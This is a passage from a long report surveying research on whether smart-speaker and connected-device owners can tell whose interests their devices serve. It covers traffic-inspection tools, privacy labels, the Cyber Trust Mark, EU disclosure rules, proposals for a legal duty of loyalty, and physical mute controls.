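| The television tells its maker what the games console is showing | Yes | 10% | 0.81 | 70% | 0.09 |
| The light bulb's maker learns when the lights go on | Yes | 20% | 0.64 | 60% | 0.16 |
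| A bedtime-story skill's developer receives the child's name | Yes | 30% | 0.49 | 70% | 0.09 |
| The speaker sends conversation to its maker all day | No | 10% | 0.01 | 90% | 0.81 |
| The speaker records while its microphones are off | No | 10% | 0.01 | 90% | 0.81 |
| **Brier score** | | | **0.39** | | **0.39** |

A trust questionnaire would place these two owners at opposite ends of the scale, but they predict equally badly. Either would do better by answering 50% every time, which scores 0.25. The trusting owner overlooks interests that the device serves, while the suspicious owner's worst errors come from imagining interests that it doesn't serve.

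Suppose the suspicious owner then reads a reassuring leaflet and lowers all her estimates by 40 percentage points. She trusts her devices more, but her score worsens to 0.42 because she now thinks the three behaviours that do happen are less likely. If she had instead learned only that the last two behaviours don't happen, and lowered those estimates to 10%, her score would have improved to 0.07.

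The choice of behaviours matters as much as the arithmetic. If devices did all five, people who suspected everything would score well, and any alarming leaflet would seem to educate its readers. A fair test needs many more than five items, with a mixture of things devices do and don't do.

### What written explanations changed

Seymour and Such tested explanations on 1,290 UK owners of voice assistants. Each owner read about a fictional assistant that worked offline, used its provider's online services, or also used third-party skills. Every explanation included a basic description of how the assistant handled a request. Some added information about reliability, privacy, security or a combination of these, giving eight explanations for each assistant.

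In the fullest version, someone called Morgan orders coffee through a skill. The reliability text says that the assistant sometimes mishears, and may open the wrong skill or order something by accident. The privacy text says that such a mistake can send Morgan's address and card details to the wrong company. It also says that the provider stores the recording and uses it to personalise skills and improve speech recognition. The security text says that some skills may copy another skill's name to commit fraud.

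Participants then rated eight statements on a seven-point scale, with higher scores meaning more concern. Among those who read the privacy text, also reading about reliability added 0.84 points to concern about whether the assistant would work. People who read only the added reliability text rated a privacy breach as 0.66 points more likely than people who read only the added privacy text did.

Seymour and Such conclude that privacy explanations reduced privacy concerns. But the significant differences were between people who read about privacy and people who read about reliability or security. Answers from people who read the privacy text alone did not differ significantly on any question from answers from people who read the basic description. The privacy text may therefore have reassured people, or it may have worried them less than the other texts did.

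If the text did reassure people, the researchers suggest two possible reasons. People may have expected worse practices than the text described, so reading it corrected an exaggerated fear. Or they may have relaxed because somebody had evidently thought about the risks, without learning what the company does with their recordings. The survey doesn't show which explanation is correct, but only the first would mean that people became better informed.

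The extra worry about reliability wasn't necessarily a mistake either, because real assistants mishear people and smart speakers sometimes record by accident. A company that chose its explanations by how much they reassured customers would leave this information out.

The researchers also asked people to explain the assistant in their own words. In a sample of 400 answers, nearly all included something from the text and very few contained a mistake. Nobody mentioned skills that copy another skill's name or collect data without permission, although a sixth of the survey's participants had read about them. People could reread the text before answering, so this exercise tested their ability to restate an explanation rather than use it to predict what a device would do.

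### Why benevolence did not budge

One of the eight statements was meant to measure trust in the benevolence of vendors, and it was the closest of the eight to a question about whom the assistant serves. Neither the kind of explanation nor the kind of assistant significantly affected the answers. The survey gives little reason to think that this is because people's beliefs about a company's motives are hard to change.

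None of the explanations discussed the vendor's motives. Seymour and Such left out any information about the fictional assistant's vendor to keep the comparison simple, and their "trust" text was about reliability. Participants had no basis for forming a new view of the company, and the researchers suspect that participants answered with the makers of their own devices in mind.

The statement was also a poor measure of benevolence. Participants judged whether knowing that the assistant let companies collect data about domestic habits "would restrict me from owning/using it". Someone could think a company entirely selfish and still use its speaker to play music. The statement also told participants about the data collection, so it could hardly measure whether an explanation had made them aware of the collection.

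The pattern of answers is another reason for doubt. People who expressed more concern on the other seven statements tended to express less on this one. People who cared more about security were also more concerned on every statement except this one. Seymour and Such suggest that the mention of companies may have changed how people answered. Scoring the answers in the wrong direction would produce the same pattern but would not hide a difference between the explanations.

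The kind of assistant did affect a related belief about the manufacturer's integrity. People's faith that a manufacturer would use their data only with consent was a third of a point lower when its assistant used third-party skills than when it worked offline. Using only the manufacturer's own online services made no significant difference. People therefore responded to the presence of other companies, even though most didn't mention them when they explained the assistant.

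### What a traffic report can reveal

A written explanation describes devices in general, but a traffic report can show people what their own devices are doing. *IoT Inspector* (Huang, Apthorpe and colleagues, 2019) describes a free program that does this from an ordinary computer. Every two seconds, the program sends each device the user has chosen a message that gives the computer's address as the router's, and sends the router a message that gives the computer's address as the device's. Data passing between the device and the router then goes through the computer, which records the data's destination and size.

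The program matches internet addresses to company names where it can and labels those on a list of known advertisers and trackers. One screenshot shows a Samsung television exchanging 425 kilobytes with Netflix and 603 kilobytes with samsungacr.com, which the program labels as an advertising or tracking service. The "acr" presumably stands for automatic content recognition. Even an owner who had never heard of that technology could see that the television was exchanging data with something besides Netflix.

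Between the program's release in April 2019 and the time Huang and colleagues wrote, 4,322 people used it to collect data from 44,956 devices. In the labelled data from the first month, televisions from 14 of 19 makers contacted advertising or tracking services. These users were evidently curious, but half of those who successfully collected data that month collected about 35 minutes' worth or less. A device that sends data to its maker once a night could therefore have appeared to send none.

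The program also doesn't show what the data contains or why a device sent it. This matters most when a company plays several roles. Amazon might use a request to answer a question, train a model and influence an advertisement, but the program would show only a single transfer to Amazon. In the Echo audit, the fictional customer interested in navigation attracted higher advertising bids even though its skills contacted only Amazon. Even a careful reader of that speaker's traffic report would have seen no third parties and might have concluded that no advertiser was involved.

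### When a report confirms suspicion

Khatun, Sheikh Rezaei and their co-authors tested how people react to these reports. They invited everyone on the program's waiting list, and 152 people answered questions before seeing their report. The researchers asked them to complete a second survey after at least five minutes with the report, but only 35 did. Those 35 and the people who dropped out had given similar answers beforehand, but people who found the report dull or upsetting may have been more likely to drop out.

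Before seeing the report, participants rated the statement "My Smart Devices keep my best interests when handling my personal data". Afterwards, they rated whether most of their expectations about how the devices handled their data had been confirmed. People whose initial trust was one standard deviation higher rated confirmation 0.885 standard deviations higher.

The second question didn't cover what people had expected, so this doesn't show that trusting people were right about their devices. Someone who expects a television to report everything to advertisers, and then sees it contacting them, can truthfully say that her expectations were confirmed.

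At least some participants seem to have answered this way. Beforehand, 15 of the 35 disagreed that their devices kept their best interests in mind, and 11 agreed. Afterwards, 28 said their expectations had been confirmed. These 28 must include at least eight of the 15 who had disagreed, because only 20 participants had not.

Owners who said a report confirmed their expectations may also have been wrong. An owner who expected a few transfers to a company she recognised might see some and feel she was right, while overlooking an unfamiliar name further down the list. Khatun and colleagues did not keep a record linking each person's answers to the report they saw, so nobody can check whose expectations matched the data.

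The strong link between trust and confirmation may therefore reflect people's general attitudes to their devices more than the evidence in the reports. People who like their devices may tend to agree with favourable statements about them both before and after reading a report. Only three of the 35 said that their expectations had not been confirmed. That is surprisingly few if the reports were testing people's beliefs, because those beliefs had differed so much.

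### More advertising, much the same answers

Khatun and colleagues followed the field study with an experiment in which they controlled what people saw. They asked 132 American adults to name the smart speaker, television or camera they used most, and then showed them an invented report on it. The report looked live, with a progress bar that appeared to show their network data being analysed. At the end, the researchers told participants that the report was fake.

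Both versions of the report showed the device uploading 842 kilobytes to its maker. The first also showed it uploading 90 kilobytes to advertising companies, and the second showed 1.2 megabytes going to them, about 13 times as much. If people use such reports to judge whom a device serves, the second version should have made them warier.

On average, revealing what the device did had no significant effect on how worried people were about data collection, whether they thought the device's benefits outweighed its risks, or whether they planned to keep using it. People who saw more advertising traffic ended up slightly less worried and slightly happier with the trade-off, but those differences could be due to chance.

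The report did affect how strongly some later answers depended on earlier ones. After the high-advertising version, people's confidence in using the device depended more on their earlier confidence, and their plans to keep using it depended less on their earlier plans. The second result only just reached statistical significance and was one of a dozen comparisons, so it could easily be due to chance.

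People may not have known whether 1.2 megabytes was a lot. A megabyte is very little data for a film but a lot for a list of programme titles, and few owners have reason to know this. In a separate check, 30 people saw both reports and rated the high-advertising one clearly higher for the amount of data shared with advertisers (3.97 compared with 2.67). But they could compare the two reports, whereas people in the main experiment saw only one.

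The most relevant belief here is how far participants expected the device to put their interests first. They rated it only before seeing the report, so the experiment didn't directly test whether the report changed it. The wording of the rating is also ambiguous, since "I expect" can be a prediction or a demand, as when a parent says "I expect you home by ten". Every participant saw a report, so the researchers could compare reports showing more advertising traffic with those showing less, but couldn't compare seeing a report with seeing none.

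Participants' own words revealed more than the ratings did. Asked whether the device's data practices were consistent with their expectations, 65 people in each group answered:

| Answer | High advertising traffic | Low advertising traffic |
|---|---|---|
| **Consistent with expectations** | 39 | 38 |
| It is normal or unavoidable | 11 | 4 |
| It matched what they already knew | 23 | 18 |
| It was less than they expected | 4 | 16 |
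| It was broadly as expected, with some surprise | 5 | 1 |
| **Inconsistent, or a reason for distrust** | 12 | 7 |
| **Neutral, no expectations or other** | 14 | 20 |

Nearly the same number of people in each group called the report consistent, but they meant different things by it. Those given the high-advertising report were more often resigned, while those given the low-advertising report were more often relieved. One person in the high-advertising group answered yes, then complained that smart devices were "using and abusing our data".

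The 20 people who saw less than they had expected had been too suspicious, according to the report, but the analysis counted them among those whose expectations were met. Their relief had no factual basis, because the researchers had chosen the numbers to create a contrast and not to match any real device. If someone's television did send a lot of data to advertisers, the low-advertising report made its owner feel better but made their beliefs less accurate, until the researchers explained that the numbers were not real.

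The researchers seem to have recognised part of the problem. For the experiment, they added statements about confirmation that mentioned the device putting the person's interests first. They dropped the original statement from the field study because it fitted poorly with the new ones. With the new scale, prior expectations still predicted confirmation, but less strongly (0.469).

### Six weeks with Aretha

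People in these studies reacted within minutes. In *Informing the Design of Privacy-Empowering Tools for the Connected Home*, Seymour, Kraemer and colleagues (2020) instead gave three households several weeks with Aretha, a small computer that constantly displayed where the home's data went. For the first two weeks, it only showed the traffic. It then added short lessons on how companies use data, and for the last two weeks it let people block a device from contacting a company.

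The displays recorded 19 devices, including phones and laptops, contacting 428 destinations. At first people mostly wanted to know who was receiving their data, but over time they became more interested in what the devices were sending and why. In one home, a son noticed the traffic to a weather service and asked his father why they were sending it so much data.

At first, the father described privacy as "give and take" and had a little faith that devices worked as their makers said. By the end, he was talking about how companies balanced users' needs against advertising revenue, and he insisted that the balance should favour users. He seems to have reached this question of loyalty by watching his own devices, since he had skipped much of the teaching as too basic.

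The display also drew attention to some companies more than others. On average, the top three destinations received 74% of a home's data, but only the father remarked on how much was going to Google and Facebook. The other two participants were more concerned about names they didn't recognise. An unfamiliar company might be an advertiser, or it might only be delivering the pictures on a web page. The amount of data is also a poor guide to a company's role, since streaming a film uses far more data than reporting its title.

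One man looked up unfamiliar companies in the UK's official register and decided to avoid those he considered unethical. He also wanted to stop buying from Amazon's partners, which he tried to identify by seeing where data went when he used Amazon. He may have been right about some of them, but Aretha showed only that data had gone to a company, so he could have been boycotting a business that had no stake in what he bought.

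People made little use of the blocking tool because they had too many destinations to judge individually and were afraid of breaking something. When the father blocked one company, comments disappeared from YouTube videos, which discouraged him from trying again. The third participant's family found simpler measures. Their daughter stopped sharing accounts with friends, and they considered using a spare email address to sign up for apps. The mother said she felt more in control of their data.

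The study by Seymour and colleagues followed only three households, all of which had volunteered and received £200 in vouchers. *Augmented Reality's Potential for Identifying and Mitigating Home Privacy Leaks* (2023), which presents a later tool of the same kind, notes that only one participant had more than a phone, a tablet and an Alexa device. It also states that Aretha's blocking tool was never deployed, but the missing YouTube comments contradict this. Seymour and colleagues asked participants at the start what data they thought their devices shared and with whom, but didn't measure how well those beliefs matched the devices' traffic. The households clearly knew more company names by the end. They may also have become better at predicting their devices' behaviour, but nobody tested this.

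### Acting on a report and learning from it

People sometimes act on a report without learning much from it. In the experiment by Khatun and colleagues, participants could mark transfers they would like to block. The best predictor of whether they did so was how much they disliked online data collection before they saw the report. In the field study, the best predictor was whether people thought their devices' benefits outweighed the risks. Marking a transfer didn't stop it, so neither group had to live with the consequences, whereas the Aretha households could lose something they used.

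The clearest evidence that a display can make people's beliefs more accurate comes from a study of web browsing. Weinshel, Wei and colleagues (*Oh, the Places You've Been!*, 2019) built a browser extension that recorded the trackers on each page a person visited and estimated what those trackers could infer. For example, eight trackers on one website might have learned that someone was interested in home improvement. They randomly assigned 425 people to use one of six versions for a week. Some versions gave only a general explanation like those advertising networks provide, while the fullest showed people the trackers they had encountered and the interests those trackers might have inferred.

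After using the extension for a week, people had a more accurate idea of how much tracking occurred. The full version also made them more likely than the general explanations did to say they would protect themselves, for example with private browsing. Weinshel and colleagues could only approximate the inferences advertisers make, because advertisers keep their methods secret.

Participants had greatly underestimated tracking at the start, so almost anything that raised their estimates, possibly even a frightening leaflet, would have made them more accurate. Raising estimates would also improve the trusting owner's score in the invented test, at least up to a point, but it would reinforce the suspicious owner's belief that her speaker records while its microphones are off. Owners of household devices both underestimate and overestimate what their devices collect, so a helpful display would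 have to raise some of their estimates and lower others. A single rating of trust or concern cannot show whether it has done that.

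## What can labels and disclosure rules tell a buyer?

Most people in those studies already owned the devices they were learning about. Someone choosing a speaker in a shop can't inspect its network traffic, so she depends on what the seller tells her. The seller usually gives a price, a list of features and the web address of a privacy policy.

### Why privacy policies are a poor guide to loyalty

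Few buyers read privacy policies, and those who do often find them hard to understand. Khatun and colleagues cite the Echo audit's finding that more than half of Alexa skills had no privacy policy on their installation page. Most of the policies that did exist were generic and covered several of a developer's products.

Even a buyer who reads the privacy policy carefully would learn little about whom the device serves. The policy sets out what the company may do with data, and the company's lawyers have good reason to keep it broad. European data-protection law lets a company list "categories of recipients", such as advertising partners, instead of naming each recipient. The EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that people can usually demand the names of companies that have received their data, but this doesn't help a shopper whose data hasn't been collected yet. Policies also deal mainly with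 data, so an assistant could handle a buyer's information exactly as promised and still suggest Brand A's dishwasher tablets over cheaper ones.

Clear disclosure can mislead buyers. Khatun and colleagues cite research in which people judged companies more benevolent if their privacy policies were transparent. A company that sells its customers' data might therefore seem more caring if it explains clearly how it does so.

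### How experts designed a label

A label like the nutrition table on a cereal box is short. To decide what belongs on one, Emami-Naeini, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Ask the Experts*, interviewed 22 American privacy and security experts, who suggested 47 items. The experts then answered two surveys, in which they saw the reasons other experts had given for and against each item. Each expert judged only a third of the list, so about seven people judged each item. The label had two layers, one printed on the box and a longer one online, which shoppers could reach through a QR code.

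Most experts wanted 12 items on the box, including the types of sensor and data and the date when security updates would end. None of the 12 covered who would receive the data or why. The experts were split over whether to print recipients' names, partly because a company's partners change. Six of the seven who considered the purposes of data collection thought the purposes would not fit on the box.

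The researchers then showed a prototype to 15 people who had bought connected devices. All 15 were concerned when they saw that companies could share or sell their information, and eight said that who received it was among the most important facts for choosing a product. The researchers moved the information about recipients and purposes onto the box. Participants also asked for a link to the privacy statements of compatible products such as Alexa, evidently aware that a camera's maker might not be the only company involved.

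A buyer who reads the finished label for an imaginary camera learns that the manufacturer receives the video, uses it for "device functions" and "research", and does not sell it. This tells her more about whom the camera serves than most packaging does, although she can't tell whose research it is. The label has no section for how a device chooses what to recommend or which shop to order from. This omission hardly matters for a camera, but it would for a smart speaker.

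### Which facts put buyers off

*Which Privacy and Security Attributes Most Impact Consumers' Risk Perception* (Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues) tested the label's contents on 1,371 American online workers in January 2020. Participants imagined buying a smart speaker or a smart light bulb, for themselves or as a gift, at a price they could afford. The package carried a label with one fact and a plain explanation of it. Each participant saw three such labels, drawn at random from 33, and rated how each fact changed their sense of the risk and their willingness to buy.

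The percentages below are estimates from the study's statistical model for a typical participant who doesn't own a smart light bulb and is buying one for personal use.

| Fact on the label | Chance of seeing more risk | Chance of being less willing to buy |
|---|---|---|
| The company sells data to third parties | 96% | 92% |
| The device has no access control, such as a password | 95% | 88% |
| The company shares data with third parties | 92% | 83% |
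| The device gets no security updates | 90% | 79% |
| The company uses data to make money | 85% | 80% |
| The company uses data to make the device work | 48% | 31% |
| The company does not sell data | 4% | 4% |
| The company does not share data | 2% | 2% |

Selling data to third parties alarmed people most. The fifth fact is more relevant to loyalty, because it is the only one that states a commercial motive. People saw less risk in it than in missing security updates, but it put them off buying about as much. Perhaps some objected to the company profiting from their data even if they didn't expect to be harmed.

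A label can also put buyers off a company that follows good practice. An industry guideline recommends fixing the most serious security flaws within a month. When people read that a company took a month on average, they saw more risk and were less willing to buy, because most thought a few days was reasonable. A company that disclosed this figure could therefore lose customers to one that didn't.

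These percentages probably exaggerate the effect a label would have in a shop, as the researchers acknowledge. Participants saw each fact alone, whereas a shopper would consider it alongside a dozen others and the price. When tested, at least 90% of participants could pick out what the label had told them for nearly every fact. This shows that they read the label, but not that they could predict anything about the device that the label didn't state.

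*Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?* (Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of whether people would back such preferences with money. The study was "incentive-compatible", meaning that its 180 participants had a financial reason to state what a device was really worth to them. They would pay significantly more for better practices. The largest premium was for storing data online without identifying the customer, and the smallest was for adding a second login step to a password, which many considered a nuisance. The study tested five security and privacy factors, so it did not measure what people would pay for unbiased recommendations.

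In *IoT Market Dynamics*, Vetrivel, Bouwmeester and colleagues (2024) found signs in sales records that affordable devices sold better when shops displayed relevant security and privacy information. They could not establish why. Companies that advertise their security may also make better products, which could explain the higher sales.

### Can buyers believe a label the seller wrote?

Most of the evidence on the accuracy of privacy labels comes from phone apps, whose developers fill in the labels for Apple's and Google's stores. In 2023 the Mozilla Foundation compared the labels of 40 popular Android apps with the apps' privacy policies and found discrepancies in nearly 80% of them. Google objected that a policy often covers all of a company's products, while a label covers one app. The objection is fair, and Mozilla didn't check the labels or policies against what the apps did. But a buyer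 who finds that a label and a policy conflict still can't tell which to believe.

An honest seller's label can still be wrong. Tianshi Li and colleagues (2022) watched 12 developers fill in Apple's privacy labels and found that they left out data their apps collected and listed data their apps did not collect. Some had misunderstood Apple's definitions. Such errors can lead buyers to overlook a real interest or to imagine one that doesn't exist.

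Pardis Emami-Naeini, who led the label studies, recommends making labels mandatory because companies that fear losing customers could otherwise opt out, according to Duke Today's *Smart Devices* (2023). Publishing the technical details has some value even if shoppers ignore them, because journalists and consumer groups could read them and warn the public, as one participant in the 2020 interviews pointed out.

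A label that is true on the day of sale can become false after an update, as Samsung's refrigerators showed. The prototype addresses this by printing the software version it describes, but the buyer would still have to notice that her device now runs a different one.

### The US Cyber Trust Mark

The Cyber Trust Mark is a planned logo for connected household products that meet American cybersecurity standards. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) created the voluntary programme in 2024, but the logo is not yet in shops. On 27 October 2026 the agency asked for comments on how to run the programme. According to the law firm Wiley's *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program*, the commissioner in charge wants labels on products in 2027, and the FCC has not settled the required security controls or testing methods.

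The FCC proposes that manufacturers renew their certification every three years, and it may require more frequent checks on baby monitors, security cameras and children's products. The public can comment until 23 December (*FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026)).

A QR code beside the mark would lead to a public registry. The rules, published in the eCFR (the US government's online edition of its regulations), require ten kinds of information. These include who made the product, which laboratory tested it, how to change the password and how long the maker promises security updates, but not what sensors the product has, who receives the buyer's data or who pays for a place in its recommendations. Consumer Reports (2023) had asked the FCC to make manufacturers disclose a product's sensors, the data it collects and who has access to that data. The FCC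 can still add items to the registry.

The programme also leaves out third-party components that the manufacturer doesn't control, which presumably include most skills. Independent testing should make the mark more reliable than a label the seller writes, but the mark is only evidence that a device can keep intruders out. It doesn't cover advertisers and partners to whom the maker gives access, so a buyer who takes the word "Trust" to mean that the device will act in her interest would be confusing competence with benevolence.

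### What European rules add

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is compulsory, but it has a similar gap, because the information it requires for buyers doesn't include whose products a device promotes. Since September 2026, makers of connected products have had to report serious security incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting. Most of the other duties begin in December 2027, when buyers will start to get the maker's contact details, the product's intended purpose, instructions for using it safely and the month in which security support ends.

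The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, is more useful. Before selling a connected product, the seller must describe the data the product can generate, where that data is stored and how the owner can get it. If the product comes with an online service, the customer must also learn which company expects to hold the data, what that company will use it for and whether it intends to let third parties use it. Someone buying a smart light bulb could therefore learn that its maker receives data, which most people who drew the path of such a request had missed. But the rules cover only data, so the seller need not disclose which brand of bulb the accompanying app will recommend when this one fails.

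Article 50 of the EU's AI Act gives buyers limited help. Since August 2026, it has required companies to design AI systems that talk to people so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Most people who talk to Alexa already know this. Other parts of the article cover synthetic media, deepfakes and systems that infer emotions. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems and gave existing systems more time to mark synthetic content, but did not add a duty to reveal whose interests an assistant serves. Article 50 also does not require companies to say that a chatbot is trying to persuade people, although this was the more effective disclosure in the UK experiment.

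### Advertisements without a page

Advertising rules come closest to showing whom a device serves, although regulators wrote most of them before assistants began selling things. In the United States, the FTC treats an advertisement that passes for independent advice as deceptive. Under its endorsement guides, revised in 2023, a spoken claim needs a spoken disclosure at a volume and speed that ordinary people can easily follow. A small "Sponsored" label in an app would therefore be a poor way to inform someone who only hears the suggestion. The guides explain how the FTC interprets the law and don't prescribe wording for voice assistants.

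American radio has a stricter rule. A station that takes money to broadcast something must announce that it was paid and by whom. The rule covers broadcasters, so it would not apply to a company that takes money to have its smart speaker suggest a song.

The EU's E-Commerce Directive requires online services to make clear which content is advertising and which person or company it appears on behalf of. A customer in Europe should therefore be able to learn that an assistant's suggestion is paid for and who is behind it. The directive does not require the assistant to disclose that it passed over a cheaper product.

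### Should the law require loyalty?

Some legal scholars want to change whom a device serves, rather than improve how it is described to buyers. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), Jack Balkin compares online companies with doctors and lawyers because people depend on their expertise, have to trust them with sensitive information and can't easily check what they do. He argues that such companies should owe their users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, though narrower ones than a doctor owes a patient. The companies could still earn money from advertising but could not use people's trust to manipulate them. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog go further in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021) and would forbid companies to use data or design products in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them.

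A duty like this could protect someone who never reads a label. But in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen doubt that company directors can be loyal to both users and shareholders. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors must ultimately serve the shareholders. If a company depends on advertising, its shareholders gain from the practices that a duty to users would restrict.

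Balkin answers that directors must pursue profit within the law, so a statute requiring loyalty to users would limit what they may do for shareholders, much as pollution law does. This seems legally right, but the company's managers would still profit from the narrowest reading of "loyalty" that a court would accept. Under Balkin's version of the duty, a judge might well allow an assistant to suggest sponsored tablets that cost three cents more per wash. A customer challenging that suggestion would have a stronger case under Richards and Hartzog's version.

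A duty to "users" also doesn't specify which user. The daughter who holds the account and the mother who talks to the speaker could both claim that the duty is owed to them, and they may want opposite things.

### One disclosure, rewritten

Companies could tell buyers more without waiting for a new duty. A typical disclosure for a shopping assistant might read like this invented one:

> We may use your requests and share information with selected partners to improve our services and bring you relevant products and offers.

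This would be equally true of the loyal assistant and of the one that Brand A sponsored, so it would not help a customer work out which she had. For the sponsored assistant, an honest version could be:

> Brand A pays us to suggest its dishwasher tablets. We suggest them whenever they cost at most five cents more per wash than the cheapest well-reviewed tablets. When we do, you may pay more, and both we and Brand A earn more. The account holder can see what you asked for. You can turn off paid suggestions in the app.

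Now the buyer can predict what the assistant will do. If Brand A costs seven cents more per wash than Brand B, the assistant should suggest Brand B. If it doesn't, she can tell that the company's disclosure was false.

Few real assistants follow a rule this simple. A company whose software weighs hundreds of factors could instead publish a result, such as "When a paying brand was not the cheapest, we suggested it 80% of the time." An outside auditor could check that figure with test accounts. The rewritten disclosure would fit on a box or a set-up screen, but reading it aloud would take nearly half a minute, too long to repeat every time somebody asks for dishwasher tablets.

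## What can a device show about whom it is serving while it is in use?

If a disclosure is too long to read aloud at every request, a device could use a shorter signal, such as a light, a shutter or the name of the company that is speaking. The signal's usefulness depends on which party it reveals and whether the vendor could fake it. Software can turn on a red "muted" light while the microphone is still working, but it can't uncover a camera lens that someone has taped over.

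### Lights and mute buttons

A smart speaker's lights show what its microphones are doing. On an Echo, a blue light means that the speaker is sending audio to Amazon, and a red light means that the microphones are off. Neither colour shows who receives the request after Amazon.

People can miss or misread even an indicator light. For *Blackout and Obfuscator* (2018), Chandrasekaran, Linden and colleagues visited 24 households near an American university and had people try their speaker's mute button and two add-ons. Blackout was a remote-controlled plug that cut the speaker's power. Obfuscator played ultrasound, which people can't hear, to drown out speech at the microphone. Participants overlooked the add-ons' lights or found them confusing. The plug glowed red when the speaker had power, and some took this for a fault. On an Echo Dot, red means almost the opposite, that the microphone is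 off.

Everyone found the mute button the least convenient of the three because they had to walk over to the speaker. A few had not known it was there. Lau and colleagues also found that owners rarely used the button and considered it cumbersome.

Many people don't believe the button either. Do, Arora and colleagues (2023), in *Powering for Privacy*, interviewed ten people who avoided smart speakers mainly because of privacy. One asked, "how do I know it's actually muted?" Asking a muted speaker for the weather doesn't answer this, because the speaker could stay silent and still be listening. Amazon says the circuit can't power the red light and the microphones at the same time. If that's true, the light is hard to fake, but an owner would have to open the speaker to check.

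Doubts about indicator lights have some basis. Brocker and Checkoway, cited by Do and colleagues, found a way to turn on a MacBook's webcam without turning on its indicator light. *Tangible Privacy* (2020) warns that devices lack a "real" off button, so they may keep recording after people try to stop them.

People seem to trust a voice assistant more when they can turn off its microphone with a physical switch. Ahmad, Akter and colleagues (2022), in *Tangible Privacy for Smart Voice Assistants*, asked 261 Americans to imagine having a private conversation in a hotel room with a voice assistant nearby. Each person saw one of six designs, which combined a microphone control (a sliding switch or a button in a phone app) with an indicator of whether the microphone was on (a light, the app or a visible plug). Compared with the app button, the sliding switch raised usability ratings by about 11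 points out of 100 and also raised trust and people's sense of control. The type of indicator made no significant difference to usability or sense of control.

The participants judged pictures, so the experiment measured how convincing a switch looks. A vendor could fit a switch that only sends a request to the software, and it would feel the same as one that acts directly on the hardware.

### Making it visible that a device can't listen

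Do, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Physically-intuitive Privacy and Security*, argue that designers should rely on what people already understand about the physical world. Anyone who has hidden behind a door knows that blocking the line of sight stops others from seeing. Few people know how a microphone permission works, so they can't tell whether refusing it makes recording impossible or merely forbidden. The paper treats device makers as "honest but curious", meaning that they obey the law but have strong reasons to collect data. It proposes three principles:

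- **Direct manipulation:** the owner physically turns the sensor on or off, for example by opening a cover.
- **Perceptible assurance:** the owner can see what state the sensor is in, and the physical design guarantees that what she sees is true.
- **Alignment with intent:** the sensor starts only when the owner deliberately acts, and stops by itself when she has finished.

One webcam cover is a film that is opaque until an electric current makes it clear. The user presses a button to clear it, and it turns opaque again when a separate sensor detects that the webcam's light has gone out. Someone who secretly turned on the camera and suppressed its light would therefore film only the closed cover. Twenty people who already covered their webcams tested this design and trusted it more than a manual cover, partly because they didn't have to remember to close it.

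Sound is harder to block than light, so the microphone equivalent of covering a camera is cutting the power. Do and colleagues built Candid Mic, a wireless microphone in a hinged case. It has no battery and runs on light that falls on small cells inside the case. Closing the case shuts out the light and visibly separates the wires that run through the hinge from the cells to the microphone. An indicator inside the case turns green when it has power and magenta when it doesn't.

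Sixteen people with privacy concerns tried Candid Mic and an Echo Dot, then rated how confident they were that each couldn't hear them when muted. The median rating was 5 for Candid Mic and 2.5 for the Echo Dot, and 14 of the 16 rated Candid Mic higher. They were slightly less confident that Candid Mic would hear them when they wanted it to.

Trusting a device more does not necessarily mean judging it more accurately. Participants could see Candid Mic's wires separate, but nobody told them that the Echo Dot also has a hardware switch. If Amazon describes that switch correctly, participants were too suspicious of the Echo Dot, and a sentence of explanation might have narrowed the gap in trust between the two devices.

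The experiment also showed how such a signal could deceive people. The real prototype worked only under precise conditions, so a hidden microphone picked up participants' commands and a researcher behind a one-way mirror passed them on. A hidden battery powered the indicator. One participant saw the disconnected wires and still reasonably suspected of the device used in the experiment that "potentially it could be deception".

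*Physically-intuitive Privacy and Security* acknowledges the problem of "privacy theater". A company could hide a component that stores enough energy to keep the microphone running after the visible wires are disconnected. Disconnecting the wires guarantees that the microphone is off only if the owner can see every power source and microphone.

The paper also covers only data collection. Once someone opens the case and orders coffee, the request goes to the same servers as before. The paper suggests extending the idea to storage, for example with memory that an owner could physically destroy, but destroying it wouldn't delete a copy on Amazon's servers.

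### Who makes the signal

People judge a privacy control partly by who made it. Participants in *Blackout and Obfuscator* trusted the add-on privacy controls more than the speaker's built-in mute button, but said they would trust the add-ons less if they came from the speaker's maker or a company with a similar business. One participant recommended "a competing company" as the maker.

The iPhone shows an orange dot when an app is using the microphone, and Do and colleagues point out that people can believe it because Apple's interests differ from the app developer's. The same dot would be weaker evidence about Apple's own software. Do and colleagues propose selling speakers without microphones, so that owners could buy the microphone from another company. That company would have less reason to help the speaker's maker listen. However, it could have its own reasons to collect data, and the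 owner would have to judge two companies instead of one.

### Unplug, mute, avoid

Owners who doubt their device's signals often create their own. Alorini, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unplug, Mute, Avoid*, studied 16 people in Saudi Arabia who used Amazon or Google speakers. For a week, participants kept privacy diaries, marked their speakers on maps of their homes and responded to hypothetical situations, and then they gave interviews.

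Many participants muted their speakers, but some did not believe that muting worked. One woman said, "I didn't trust the mute button… I just unplug the speaker." Others kept sensitive subjects out of their requests. One participant's household had noticed recommendations that seemed to follow conversations, and now turned the assistant off before talking privately.

They were also protecting themselves from other people. Several kept the speaker in a bedroom, where guests couldn't easily use it, and one 19-year-old had not told his family about it. Another man recalled a female visitor who was uncomfortable near a device with a camera. Modesty norms may make such situations more common in Saudi homes, but only three of the 16 participants were women, so the study provides little evidence of how women there see the devices.

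One of the invented situations concerned loyalty more directly. A speaker overhears talk of a family gathering and orders food and supplies by itself. Participants called this a violation of privacy, and one said they would "cancel the order and remove my credit card". Removing the card is sensible because it prevents such purchases whatever the speaker hears and whichever company would have earned from them.

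Unplugging the device is the most reliable of these measures, but it stops the vendor, the skill developers and a curious brother all at once, so the owner doesn't learn which of them she had reason to worry about. It also doesn't affect requests the vendor already holds.

### Processing in the home

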